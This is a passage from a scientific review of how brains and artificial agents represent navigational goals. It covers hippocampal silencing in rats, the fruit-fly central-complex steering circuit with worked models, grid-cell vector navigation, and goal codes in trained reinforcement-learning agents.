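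Several simpler explanations don't fit the results. Both groups had to remember a new well every day, so a general loss of recent memory would have harmed both. Heat or distraction from the light would also have affected the control rats. The neurons briefly fired somewhat more than usual after the light went off, just as the rat entered the arena. This rebound is unlikely to be the cause, because leaving the light on throughout the trial did at least as much harm.

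A difference in difficulty between the tasks is harder to rule out. Gobbo and colleagues describe the allocentric version as arguably more complex. If the egocentric version was easy, rats doing it could have lost some ability without digging in more wrong wells.

The result also does not show which ability the light impaired. The light may have prevented the rats from recalling which well was correct, working out where it lay from the start box, or deciding between wells. It also reduced sharp-wave ripples and affected ordinary place cells along with any cells tuned to the goal. In a separate test in anaesthetised rats, it significantly inhibited only somewhat more than half of the excitatory cells, which may partly explain why accuracy did not fall to chance.

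The result fits other evidence that rats need the hippocampus for only some kinds of navigation. In *Differential functions of the dorsal and intermediate regions of the hippocampus* (2024), rats in a virtual arena still ran to a flickering landmark after the experimenters suppressed their hippocampus with a drug.

But the hippocampus is probably not essential for every allocentric task. *Evidence of allocentric spatial learning in male rats with large lesions* (2026) reports that rats with extensive hippocampal damage can still show some allocentric learning. Gobbo and colleagues also cite work in which inactivating the hippocampus with drugs did not obviously impair rats' return to a home location in an open arena, although hippocampal sequences run towards that location.

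Permanent lesions may not reliably show what an intact animal does, because the injured animal has time to find another method. In the Morris water maze, rats with hippocampal lesions often learn to swim in circles at the platform's distance from the wall. Silencing neurons with light for less than a minute gives a rat little chance to adapt, so it is better suited to showing what a trained rat normally relies on.

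### Silencing only the goal cells

None of these experiments silenced goal-direction cells, goal-distance cells or cells with convergence sinks while sparing their neighbours, and no other published study seems to have done so. The closest evidence is Wood and colleagues' finding that rats with hippocampal damage do badly on the honeycomb maze. That result would be expected whether cells with sinks or ordinary place cells guide the rat.

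Silencing only these cells is difficult because no known genetic marker distinguishes them, many are also place cells, and their tuning can change when the goal moves. Experimenters would have to identify the cells from their firing during a session and then aim light at each one. As a control, they would also need to silence the same number of place cells that are not tuned to the goal. If the goal-tuned cells guide the rat, silencing them should cause many more errors on the honeycomb maze than silencing the others. If convergence sinks are only a by-product of theta sweeps, as Yu and colleagues suggest, silencing either group should cause about the same number of errors.

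Activating the cells would be an even better test than silencing them, because an animal can get worse at a task for many reasons. If researchers activated the cells that fire most when the goal is to the left, and the rat turned left wherever the goal was, that would be strong evidence that the cells help steer it. Researchers have already steered fruit flies in roughly this way, by activating neurons they can identify in every fly.

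## The fruit fly circuit that turns a goal direction into a turn

Researchers have traced a goal signal in the fruit fly *Drosophila* from one cell type to the next until it makes the animal turn. The cells lie in the central complex, a group of linked structures in the middle of the insect brain. A connectome, a map of the connections between neurons made from electron-microscope images, shows which cell types send signals to which others. Genetically engineered fly lines let researchers record from or stimulate a chosen cell type.

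*Nature* published the two main studies together in 2024. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues recorded the cells that carry steering signals out of the central complex (*Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*). Mussells Pires, Maimon and colleagues recorded and stimulated cells that represent the goal (*Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*).

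### Keeping an angle to a landmark

Westeinde and colleagues glued a fly's head and body in place and had it walk on a foam ball that floated on air. A bright vertical bar on the surrounding screen moved as the fly turned, as a distant landmark would. Flies often pick an angle to the bar and walk along it for minutes, and different flies pick different angles. Every minute the computer jumped the bar by 90 or 180 degrees, and the fly often turned until the bar was back where it had been. The fly therefore has an allocentric goal, but that goal is a compass direction rather than a place. Because the head could not turn on the body, heading and head direction were the same, which removes an ambiguity in the bat recordings.

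The fly's sense of heading comes from EPG cells, which form a ring. One part of the ring is active at a time, and this "bump" of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, like a compass needle. According to Basu and Nagel, a fly needs this compass to hold a fixed angle to the sun but not to walk straight toward a visible landmark.

Flies seem to steer by keeping the bump at a chosen position, much as a hiker keeps a compass needle at a chosen angle. The bump shows only the current heading, so the fly must record its goal direction some other way. Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals* reports that earlier work from Maimon's laboratory led to the conclusion that other cells or connections, then undiscovered, had to store the goal.

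### Goal cells that do not follow the heading

A fly has fewer than a hundred FC2 cells, arranged in columns across the fan-shaped body, a layered part of the central complex. They also carry a bump of activity. As with the bats and rats, the experimenters had to separate the goal from the heading. Jumping the bar does this because it suddenly leaves the fly facing 90 degrees away from its unchanged goal.

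*How the fly holds a single goal* (Nanni and Lee, 2026) summarises what Mussells Pires and colleagues found. After virtual rotations of 90 degrees in either direction, the FC2 bump stayed aligned with the goal. The correlation between the FC2 bump and the goal was 0.61, compared with 0.88 between the EPG bump and the visual cue. Either the goal signal was noisier than the compass, or the experimenters' estimate of the goal was, since they had to infer it from how the fly walked.

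Stimulation lets experimenters choose the fly's goal instead of inferring it. Mussells Pires and colleagues used a laser to create a bump of activity at a chosen position among the FC2 cells. According to Basu and Nagel, the flies then oriented in an allocentric direction that depended on the bump's position. If the laser had only triggered a turn, the fly's final heading would have depended on its starting heading. Nanni and Lee report that bumps 180 degrees apart led to headings about 166 degrees apart. They take this to mean that a fly with two goals commits to one instead of averaging them. That conclusion follows only if the flies had both bumps at once, because two goals imposed one after the other would give the same headings.

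An experiment with smells shows that the FC2 signal changes as a fly's goal changes. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (Siliciano, Minni and colleagues, 2026), flies walked in darkness in a steady wind, and a computer added the smell of cider vinegar whenever a fly entered an invisible corridor. The flies followed the corridor's edge. They went in, soon turned out again, wandered in clean air and then headed back. Outside the corridor they had no cue to its location, because the wind gave only a compass reference.

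The researchers recorded EPG and FC2 cells together in six flies. Before the flies met the odour, the two bumps mostly agreed. On trips outside the corridor, the FC2 bump began to point towards the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way, while the EPG bump still showed the current heading. Silencing either cell type made the flies worse at returning.

Inside the odour, the FC2 bump followed the fly's heading again. Siliciano and colleagues also found no sign that FC2 cells represent the direction in which flies leave the corridor. The FC2 bump can therefore reflect the fly's current heading rather than a separate goal, and other cells may represent some of the fly's goals.

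### Two copies of the heading

PFL3 cells use the fly's allocentric heading and allocentric goal to determine whether it should turn left or right. They receive goal signals in the fan-shaped body and heading signals mostly through cells that relay the EPG signal. About 12 PFL3 cells excite turning-control neurons on the left side of the brain, and about 12 excite those on the right. The wiring gives the two groups copies of the heading signal that are shifted by about 67.5 degrees in opposite directions.

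A simplified model shows why the shift matters. Keep the notation used for the bats, with heading $\varphi$, goal direction $\alpha$ and egocentric goal direction $\gamma = \alpha - \varphi$, which is positive when the goal is to the left. Give each group $N$ cells, spaced evenly round the circle at angles $h_j$. Each cell adds a cosine for the goal to a cosine for the shifted heading and squares the result. The total activity of the left group is then

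$$L = \sum_j \big[\cos(h_j - \alpha) + \cos(h_j - \varphi - d)\big]^2$$

and the right group's total, $R$, is the same with $+d$ in place of $-d$. Expanding the square gives two squared cosines, each of which sums to $N/2$ over the circle, and a product of the two cosines. That product is the only part that depends on how the goal and the heading are related. Summed over all the cells, it leaves

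$$L = N\big[1 + \cos(\gamma - d)\big], \qquad R = N\big[1 + \cos(\gamma + d)\big]$$

The left group is most active when the goal is $d$ degrees to the left, and the right group when it is $d$ degrees to the right. Subtracting one from the other gives the turning command:

$$L - R = 2N \sin\gamma \, \sin d$$

The turn signal is positive, meaning a left turn, whenever the goal is to the left, and zero when the fly faces its goal. Without the shift, $\sin d$ would be zero and the two sides would always be equal.

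The squaring is essential because, if each cell only added its two inputs, each side's total would be a sum of cosines over the full circle, which is zero for any heading and goal. A constant background rate in every cell would not help, because it would raise both totals equally.

Suppose the fly faces north (90 degrees) and its goal direction is 53.1 degrees, so the goal is 36.9 degrees to its right. With 12 cells on each side and a shift of 67.5 degrees, the left total is 9.0 and the right total is 22.3. The fly turns right with a strength of 13.3.

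Westeinde and colleagues' model passes each cell's summed input through an exponential linear unit instead of squaring it. This function leaves a positive input $x$ unchanged and replaces a negative one with $e^x - 1$, so it flattens out below zero. The resulting command is only roughly a sine curve. The researchers report that other curved functions lead to the same basic conclusions, while a linear function removes the goal's influence, as it does here.

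Recordings from single cells support the curved step. The goal input to a PFL3 cell stays constant as the fly turns. If the cell only added its inputs, the goal input would raise its firing rate by the same amount at every heading, but if the cell squares their sum, the goal input also makes the peak of the heading curve taller. Westeinde and colleagues found taller peaks in cells whose preferred heading lay where the model predicts, but only in the firing rate and not in the voltage inside the cell. They conclude that the curve arises when the cell converts voltage into spikes. The test used 15 PFL3 cells divided into five groups, so each point is based on few cells.

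Westeinde and colleagues also imaged the ends of the cells' fibres in 23 flies. Activity on the right was highest when the fly faced a little to the left of its goal, and activity on the left was highest when it faced a little to the right. The difference between the sides followed the predicted wave and matched the speed and direction of the fly's turns. The fly line labelled both PFL2 and PFL3 cells, but the signal was the opposite of the one PFL2 cells give on their own, so it probably came mostly from PFL3 cells. The team did not stimulate PFL3 cells on one side, so their own evidence that these cells cause turns comes from wiring, correlation and timing, as changes in the voltage of PFL2 and PFL3 cells preceded the corrective turns.

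### When the fly faces the wrong way

The turning command follows a sine, so it is zero both when the goal is straight ahead and when it is directly behind. With the goal 170 degrees away, the command has only 17 per cent of its maximum strength. A fly steered by PFL3 cells alone would therefore turn slowly when its heading was most wrong. Real flies turned fast when they faced away from the goal, and a jump of 180 degrees produced turns at least as fast as one of 90.

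PFL2 cells seem to compensate for this. They receive nearly the same inputs as PFL3 cells, but with the heading shifted by 180 degrees, and each one sends output to both sides of the brain. In the simplified model their total activity is $P = N(1 - \cos\gamma)$, which is zero when the fly faces its goal and greatest when it faces directly away.

| Goal's angle to the fly's right | Left PFL3 total | Right PFL3 total | Command to turn right | PFL2 total |
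|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 16.6 | 16.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 36.9° | 9.0 | 22.3 | 13.3 | 2.4 |
| 90° | 0.9 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 12.0 |
| 150° | 2.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 | 22.4 |
| 180° | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0 | 24.0 |

A signal that reaches both sides equally cannot choose a direction, but it can make an existing difference larger if the next cells also respond in a curved way. Suppose the next cell on each side adds PFL2 and PFL3 activity and squares the sum. The difference between the sides becomes

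$$(R + P)^2 - (L + P)^2 = (R - L)(R + L + 2P)$$

so PFL2 activity multiplies the command. With the numbers in the table, it strengthens the turn by about 15 per cent when the goal is 36.9 degrees away and makes it almost four times as strong at 150 degrees. At exactly 180 degrees there is still nothing to multiply. Any random movement to one side then creates a small difference, which PFL2 activity enlarges. Westeinde and colleagues' model contains a stage of this kind, with a random term in the steering signal.

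In 33 flies, PFL2 cells were least active when the fly faced its goal and most active when it faced away, and strong activity went with fast turning and slow walking. The researchers then gave PFL2 cells a channel that opens in response to the molecule ATP, and puffed ATP onto them in 12 flies. The flies turned, often in an unpredictable direction, as one would expect if the cells excite both sides equally. Those that had been walking forwards stepped backwards. Flies without the channel served as controls.

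Strong steering at every angle would make a fly close to its goal overshoot and swing from side to side. In the simulations, PFL2 cells let the fly correct large errors quickly without this oscillation.

Flies do not always correct their course after a 180-degree jump. The voltage in their PFL2 and PFL3 cells changed more when they had been walking steadily and turned back than when they had been wandering and ignored the jump. Westeinde and colleagues suggest that the brain scales the inputs to these cells according to how firmly the fly is pursuing its goal.

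### A direction without a distance

The circuit does not encode how far the fly should walk. Multiplying the goal cosine by an amplitude $A$ changes the command to $2NA \sin\gamma \sin d$, so a stronger goal signal only makes the fly turn harder. In the terms used for bats and rats, the fly has an allocentric goal direction but no goal vector.

Siliciano and colleagues tested whether their flies remembered a distance as well as a direction. In one version, the corridor moved 20 millimetres away each time a fly left it. The flies kept walking in the remembered direction until they met the odour again. When the corridor vanished, they continued that way for hundreds of millimetres and did not search around the place where they had last smelled the odour. Because the edge of an odour plume drifts, only its direction may be worth remembering.

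Desert ants must keep track of distance as well as direction, because they walk straight home after a winding search for food. Basu and Nagel describe a theoretical proposal in which two vectors in the central complex, one to a home point and one to a goal, would together specify a location. The FC2 recordings contain no evidence for this proposal.

The recordings also cover only a short stretch of behaviour. In the odour task, FC2 activity indicated where a fly would turn within the next several seconds. That is much longer than a theta sweep in a rat, but the result doesn't show whether FC2 neurons can represent a sequence of goals or a journey of several stages.

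### Where the fly keeps its goal

Some goals last far longer than a trip away from an odour. In *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025) kept flies on the ball for a week or more and fed them drops of sugar. Many walked tens to hundreds of metres in roughly one direction relative to a bar. The computer rotated the scene by 90 degrees every hour, and the flies tended to turn back to their earlier direction relative to the bar.

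In another experiment, the bar disappeared for 12 hours on some nights. The flies made no overall progress in the dark because they could not correct their course, but they resumed their old direction in the morning. Between one day and the next, their direction changed by an average of 29 degrees if the night was dark and 24 degrees if the bar stayed on. Unrelated directions would differ by 90 degrees on average.

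The goal can thus survive while the fly is not pursuing it, but the bump of FC2 activity changes within seconds and, in the odour task, often followed the fly's heading. The bump is therefore unlikely to store the goal. The lasting record is probably elsewhere and sets the FC2 bump when the fly needs it.

Siliciano and colleagues propose that the record is a pattern of connection strengths. Tangential neurons run across the fan-shaped body and carry signals such as odour. Columnar neurons, including FC2, sit side by side and carry directions. If crossing the edge of the odour changed the connections between tangential and columnar neurons in proportion to the current heading signal, a cosine-shaped pattern would remain. The tangential neurons could later turn that pattern back into a bump of activity. This proposal fits the wiring, but nobody has observed the change in connections.

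Nanni and Lee used the connectome to look for the source of the goal. They conclude that FC2 cells refine a goal that other cells have set, rather than choosing between competing goals. FC2 cells suppress one another at a distance, but their wiring lacks the excitation between neighbours that such a competition normally needs, and in simulations two equal goals both persisted. Nanni and Lee's leading candidates for the cells that set the goal are the hΔ neurons, especially a type called hΔC, which link opposite halves of the fan-shaped body and supply about 28 per cent of FC2's input. A rival candidate, a loop of hΔK and PFG cells, supplies less than 0.2 per cent.

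This argument is based on wiring and simulation, without recordings. It also leaves open whether the hΔ neurons could make FC2 choose between opposite goals if their influence were strong enough. Older recordings attributed to hΔC do not answer this, because the fly line used may have labelled hΔK cells instead. The two proposals are compatible, since hΔC neurons are columnar and receive tangential input, so the connections that change could be on these neurons.

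Storing a goal for a long time is harder because the compass can shift. In the simplified model, only the difference between heading and goal matters, so adding the same angle to both changes nothing. But EPG cells have no fixed north, and the bump's position relative to the bar varies between flies and sometimes shifts within half an hour. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* points out that the direction a goal cell represents depends on its wiring and on the compass, so the same goal activity can steer an insect a different way after the compass shifts. If the compass moved by 40 degrees overnight and the stored goal did not, the fly would set off 40 degrees in the wrong direction.

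Weisman and colleagues' flies mostly did not, perhaps because days of experience with the bar make the compass unusually stable, or because the stored goal shifts along with the compass. The flies might also use a different compass, or a mechanism outside the central complex. The researchers also suggest that each fly's preference may come from a quirk in how its brain developed. That would explain why the preference lasts, but it would mean the fly had not learned it. The experiments so far do not distinguish these explanations, partly because the researchers have not managed to silence EPG cells for days at a time.

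### The missing link in mammals

Nobody has traced an equivalent circuit in a mammal, though mammals have head-direction cells, which resemble EPG cells, and several brain areas that carry information about goals. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* notes that neurons in the mammalian brainstem are active when an animal turns as it walks, and that activating them on one side can make it turn. These neurons respond when experimenters disturb the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, but what controls them is not fully understood. Basu and Nagel likewise say it is unclear how goal codes in rodents lead to movement. Yu and colleagues' model of theta sweeps includes an allocentric goal input that plays much the same role as FC2, but this input is an assumption of the model.

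The fly circuit also suggests why a similar circuit in mammals might be hard to find. A single PFL3 cell behaves like a head-direction cell whose heading tuning curve grows or shrinks depending on the goal. Egocentric goal direction, to which individual bat cells seemed to be tuned, appears only in the summed activity of the PFL3 cells on each side of the brain. Researchers who tested mammalian neurons one at a time, with a single goal throughout, could easily mistake such cells for ordinary head-direction cells. To recognise them, they would have to give the animal several goals and check whether the height of each cell's curve changed with the goal.

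## What artificial agents trained to navigate represent about their goals

The fly's steering circuit and Yu and colleagues' model of theta sweeps both need a goal direction as input, and neither explains how a brain would calculate one. One possible method uses grid cells. *Using Grid Cells for Navigation* (Bush, Barry and colleagues, 2015) showed that an animal could calculate the whole goal vector by comparing its current grid cell activity with the activity it had stored at the goal. In 2018, researchers at the AI company DeepMind gave an artificial agent both sets of activity and trained it to reach goals. Experimenters can record every unit (artificial neuron) in such an agent and change any of them, so they can see what the comparison produces.

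### Subtracting one grid code from another

Grid cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module fire in patterns with the same spacing, or period, but shifted relative to one another. Their joint activity shows the animal's position within one period, called its phase, but not how many periods it has crossed. On a straight line, a module with a period of 3 metres is in the same state at 1, 4, 7 and 10 metres.

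Combining several modules removes most of this ambiguity. Suppose the animal stands 7 metres along a line, its goal is at 19 metres, and it has three modules.

| Period of the module | Phase at 7 m | Phase at the goal, 19 m | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 m | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 m | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The two zeros mean that the distance to the goal is a multiple of both 3 and 4 metres, so it is 0, 12, 24, 36 or 48 metres. Of these, only 12 leaves the required remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The pattern repeats every 60 metres, the lowest common multiple of the three periods, so a goal 72 metres ahead or 48 metres behind would give the same differences. An animal that considers only distances up to 30 metres in either direction gets a single answer with the correct sign. On the way back from 19 to 7, the differences are 0, 0 and 3, and the answer is −12.

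Bush and colleagues write the phase difference of module $i$ as an angle $\Delta p_i$ and look for the displacement $d$ that satisfies

$$d = s_i\left(\frac{\Delta p_i}{2\pi} + n_i\right)$$

for every module at once, where $s_i$ is the module's period and $n_i$ is an unknown whole number of periods. On a floor, the animal would do this along two axes. The periods in the example are large to keep the arithmetic simple. Recorded periods run from about 25 centimetres to somewhat more than 3 metres.

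The same subtraction works between any two places, even with unexplored ground between them. This is harder with place cells. An animal could move to make its place-cell activity more like the activity stored at the goal, but if the goal is farther away than the width of the largest place field, the two patterns have nothing in common and no step makes them more alike.

The method is sensitive to errors, however. If the animal in the example misreads the difference in the 5-metre module as 1 instead of 2, the only multiple of 12 within 30 metres in either direction that fits is −24. A one-metre error in one module becomes a 36-metre error in the answer, and the animal sets off in the wrong direction. Bush and colleagues point out that distorted grids would impair the calculation unless the distortion affected all modules equally. Boccara and colleagues' finding that grid fields move towards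 rewards is awkward for the theory, because their rats would have been comparing distorted codes.

Bush and colleagues simulated several circuits that could do the subtraction. In some, "vector cells" receive input from pairs of grid cells, one active for the current place and one for the goal. Each vector cell fires when the goal is a certain distance away along one axis, wherever the animal and the goal are. In another circuit, the grid cells' activity runs ahead from the animal's position along an axis until it matches the stored code of the goal, and the time this takes gives the distance. Unlike the sweeps that Yu and colleagues found, these need not point at the goal. All the circuits give an allocentric vector, which the brain would still have to convert into a turn.

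The vector ignores obstacles. If a wall forces the animal at (1, 1) to go round a corner at (4, 1) to reach its goal at (4, 5), the grid code still gives 3 units east and 4 north, which leads into the wall. *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments* describes a model that deals with this by changing the destination used in the calculation. With the corner as a subgoal, the vector is 3 units east, and once the animal gets there, the real goal gives 4 units north. The subtraction stays the same, but another part of the system has to represent the route through the corner, so the model needs both of the classic ideas, the route and the vector.

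### The agent that received a stored goal code

DeepMind (2018) presented its agent as a test of the theory that grid cells support this kind of navigation. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) built the agent in two stages, described in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*.

They first trained a network on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. The network received the speed and turning rate of a simulated rat in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. It was recurrent, so its activity at each moment depended on its earlier activity. Its task was to reproduce the activity of 256 artificial place cells, which represented the rat's position, and 12 artificial head-direction cells, which represented its heading. A layer of 512 units connected the recurrent part to this output. A training method called dropout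 switched off a random half of these units at every step.

After training, the network's position error over a 15-second run was 16 centimetres, compared with 91 for an untrained network. In the layer with dropout, 129 units (25 per cent) fired in patterns resembling those of grid cells. The periods of these patterns clustered around 47, 70 and 106 centimetres, much as rat grid cells fall into modules with different periods.

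In the second stage, Banino and colleagues connected a network of this kind to a second recurrent network, the policy network, which chose the agent's movements. They trained the policy network by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its connections to collect more reward. The agent saw a virtual arena through a camera and had to find an unmarked goal. Each time it reached the goal, it earned 10 points and restarted from a random place. The goal stayed in the same place throughout each 90-second episode, then moved.

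The designers built in the goal code. Whenever the agent reached the goal, the program copied the grid layer's activity at that moment and kept supplying it to the policy network, along with the grid activity for the agent's current position. The policy network therefore received both of the inputs that Bush and colleagues' method compares, but it was not programmed to compare them.

The most direct evidence that the agent used its stored goal code to navigate comes from an experiment in which Banino and colleagues replaced that code with the grid activity for another place in the arena. The agent went straight to that place and circled there, although there was no reward. Mussells Pires and colleagues did a similar test in flies, using a laser to stimulate the goal cells. Their stimulation imposed a direction on the fly, whereas the swapped code gave the agent a place, from which its policy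 network still had to work out a direction.

Banino and colleagues also looked for that direction in the policy network. They recorded its activity in 200 episodes, just after the program had first moved the agent away from the goal, when the agent had information about the goal's location but had had no chance to learn a route from its new position (*Supplemental Information for Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, 2018). A linear decoder estimated the Euclidean distance and allocentric direction of the goal from this activity. The correlation between decoded and real values was higher in the grid agent than in an agent that received the true activity of artificial place cells in place of the grid code, by 0.17 for distance and 0.22 for direction. In multi-room mazes, the differences grew to 0.44 and 0.52.

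These two quantities make up an allocentric goal vector, and since the policy network did not receive either one, it must have learned to compute them. The analysis did not cover egocentric direction, although the agent needed an egocentric signal somewhere because it turned and stepped relative to its own body. It also did not cover path distance, which differs from Euclidean distance in the mazes. The decoder used the whole network, so it does not show whether single units were tuned to the goal as single neurons were in the bats.

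Banino and colleagues got a less clear result when they silenced a quarter of the units in the stored goal code, choosing either the most grid-like units or units at random.

| Units silenced in the goal code | Average score | Correlation for decoded distance |
|---|---|---|
| Most grid-like quarter | 126.1 | 0.38 |
| Random quarter | 152.5 | 0.45 |
| Units with several irregular fields | 151.7 | Not reported |

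Silencing the grid-like units lowered the agent's score more than silencing random units did. But an intact agent in the same arena scored 289, so silencing any quarter of the goal code seems to have lowered the score by far more than the difference between grid-like and random units. The comparison with 289 is rough because the agent in the silencing experiment had trained with an incomplete goal code. The difference between grid-like and random units is 0.38 of the standard deviation of the scores. The published interval, 0.34 to 0.42, looks much too narrow. With 100 episodes in each condition, the standard formula gives about 0.10 to 0.66, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

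An agent trained with no goal code at all did no better than a standard reinforcement-learning agent without a grid or place code.

The grid agent could also find its way around walls. In one maze, only the last of five corridors towards the goal was open until the agent had reached the goal once. All five then opened, and the agent mostly took the more direct ones. In another, the shortest corridors had been closed throughout training, so the agent had never seen inside them, but it used them as soon as they opened. The comparison agents kept to the longer route. The grid agent must have combined the vector with some learned way of avoiding barriers, since a vector alone would have led it into the walls. In the mazes with several rooms, an object marked the goal, so some of the agent's success there may have come from seeing it.

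### Do grid-like units come from the task or from the designers?

The grid-like units attracted the most attention but were the least robust part of the result. Banino and colleagues reported that none appeared without dropout or a similar constraint on training. In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete made a general case against such models in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained networks on path integration with many combinations of architecture and settings. Nearly all learned the task, but very few developed grid-like units, and whether they did depended largely on the output the networks were trained to produce. For example, grids were much more likely if each artificial place cell had a ring of suppressed activity around its field than if its field was a plain bump.

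Banino and colleagues' result was appealing because grid cells emerged without being built into the network. If a network can track its position well without grid cells, and produces them only when the designer picks a particular training target, then path integration does not explain why they appear.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues, whose own networks were among the models criticized, replied the same year in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that existing theory already predicted which targets and constraints should produce hexagonal grids, and that the grids appeared reliably in those cases and not in others. Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that this theory was only a rough guide to what trained networks do, and that the reply had in effect confirmed their point. By then both sides agreed that the result depends on the conditions of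 training, but they disagreed about whether those conditions are a natural description of the brain's problem or a way for researchers to build the grids in.

Other work suggests that a grid-like unit alone provides little information about navigation. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reproduced grid-like units in networks that path integrate with the help of vision, given suitable training parameters, but also found similar behaviour in networks trained on non-spatial tasks.

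*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about why grid cells exist, is more favourable to the path-integration account. It concludes that recurrent networks trained to path integrate naturally develop a module of grid cells, and that path integration aligns the axes of their grids. But it describes several networks that produced only one module, which is too few for the vector calculation. With the 3-metre module alone, the animal at 7 metres has the same code as the goal at 19 metres, so the calculated difference would be 0, as if the animal had already arrived.

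The dispute matters less for what Banino and colleagues found about goals. The swap and decoding results describe how the policy network uses the grid code it receives, and they would hold even if the designers had written that code by hand. The dispute does weaken the argument from the agent to the brain, because the fact that an agent uses a grid code when it has one is not evidence that rats use theirs this way.

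### How the task and the available actions shape the code

Banino and colleagues' agent used an allocentric goal code because its designers supplied one. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, asked which reference frame an agent develops when it gets only images. Their agent moved around a virtual room 2.75 metres square with differently coloured walls. It learned by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates how much future reward each action will bring.

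In the "guidance" task, the goal was an unmarked place that never moved. In the "aiming" task, a red cylinder marked the goal, and both moved to a new place every ten trials. Some agents had allocentric actions and could step in any of six compass directions or turn to face one of them. Others had egocentric actions and could step forward or turn 60 degrees to the left or right.

Agents given both sets of actions came to prefer allocentric ones for guidance and egocentric ones for aiming. The researchers then gave agents only one set and examined the 50 units in the layer before the output. Units resembling place cells appeared in agents that did the guidance task with allocentric actions, and units tuned to the cylinder's egocentric direction and distance appeared in agents that did the aiming task with egocentric actions. Most of these units were missing when either the task or the actions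 were changed, although the agents still learned.

The likely reason is that the correct choice depends on different information for different kinds of action. If the goal is north of the agent, "step north" is correct whichever way the agent faces, so a unit that responds equally to all the views from one place is useful. "Turn left" is correct only for some headings, so an agent with egocentric actions gains nothing by merging those views. For a visible cylinder, "turn left if it is on the left" works from every place in the room, and a unit tuned to the cylinder's position relative to the agent provides the information that rule needs.

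Agents with the preferred combinations also did better in situations they had not been trained on. The researchers trained the agents on 80 per cent of the starting places or cylinder locations and tested them on the rest. In guidance, the egocentric agents had learned about as fast as the allocentric ones but did worse from new starting places, and the gap was wider in larger rooms. This difference would not have been visible from learning curves alone. Similarly, Gobbo and colleagues' two groups of rats scored equally until the curtain came down.

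Vijayabaskaran and Cheng also added noise to chosen units. This is close to silencing a single functional cell type, which nobody has managed in animals. In the guidance task with allocentric actions, noise in the place-like units did the most harm. In the aiming task, noise in a single unit of any type was catastrophic, so the units tuned to the cylinder were no more important than the others.

Neither task produced a clear goal code by the standards applied to animals. In the guidance task, the goal stayed in one place throughout training, so the connections could store the right action for each location and no unit had to signal where the goal was. The place-like units clustered only mildly around the goal. Their combined activity was about as uneven as if it had covered 84 per cent of the floor evenly and left the rest empty. In the aiming task, the cylinder was always both an object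 and the goal, as the landing platform was for the bats, so the units could be egocentric object cells that would respond just as strongly to a cylinder without a reward.

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng predict that animals that navigate allocentrically will develop more place cells than animals that navigate egocentrically. Gobbo and colleagues' results in rats only partly fit this prediction. The rats' place cells were less precise after egocentric training but did not disappear, whereas the agent's place-like units did.

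### Agents that receive no goal code

In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) based an agent on the idea that the hippocampus produces sequences by itself. An actor-critic agent has one output that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward and helps train the first. This agent saw a maze of 19 by 19 tiles from a first-person view and had to reach an invisible reward in a fixed location.

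The program reduced each image to 16 features, each active only about 2.5 per cent of the time. An active feature started a pulse of activity in its own chain of 71 units, which moved along by one unit at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = S x_t + J u_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the activity of the chain, $S$ shifts that activity one place along, and $J$ feeds the feature's signal $u_t$ into the first eight units. The designers fixed these connections and trained only the connections into and out of the chains.

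A chain of this kind records how long ago the agent saw something. If a feature responds to a certain corner, the fortieth unit of its chain is active 33 to 40 steps after the agent passes that corner. If the agent always takes the same path from there, it is in the same part of the maze each time the unit is active, so the unit has a place field. Units late in the chains had broader fields, as expected if the agent's path varied a little from trip to trip.

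With the sparse features, the agent succeeded in 86 per cent of episodes and a standard recurrent network of similar size in 56 per cent. With dense features, the agent succeeded in 71 per cent and the standard network in 93 per cent. The trained agent tended to join the same few paths from different starting points and follow them to the reward, which looks more like following learned routes than following a vector to the goal.

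No part of this 2025 agent received the goal's location, and the main analyses concern tuning to place, not to the direction or distance of the goal. Its place fields moved when the researchers moved the reward, but the agent needed about 50 million frames of further training to learn the new location, whereas Banino and colleagues' 2018 agent needed one visit. One would expect this difference if the 2025 agent stored its goal in its connections and the 2018 agent held its goal in its activity.

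Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied an agent that had to find food and water, avoid predators, and sleep in an arena of 96 by 96 squares, of which it saw only 9 by 11 at a time. After exploring a new arena, it returned to food patches it had found, often directly. It favoured patches it had visited recently and patches where it had met fewer predators. Its connections stayed fixed throughout, so it must have kept some record of the patches in its recurrent activity.

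A linear decoder could estimate the agent's position relative to its starting point from that activity, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or the future. It could not recover positions relative to the agent's body. This allocentric code depended on an extra training signal that rewarded the network for reporting its own position. Without the signal, decoding fell to chance and the agent did worse in large arenas. As with Banino and colleagues' artificial place cells, the reference frame came from the training target the designers chose.

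Decoding an agent's future position is different from decoding its goal. An agent halfway along a straight run to a food patch will reach the patch some steps later, so the decoded location could reflect a code for either the upcoming path or the destination. Dotson and Yartsev's recordings in bats have the same ambiguity.

### Agents built on convergence sinks and reward cells

Espino and Krichmar (2025), in *Vector-Based Navigation Inspired by Directional Place Cells*, took the opposite approach and began with the goal code that Ormond and O'Keefe had found in rats. Each model cell has a place field and a preferred direction of travel, and its activity is the product of the two:

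$$v = G(\text{distance to field centre}) \times \frac{1 + \cos(\theta - \theta_c)}{2}$$

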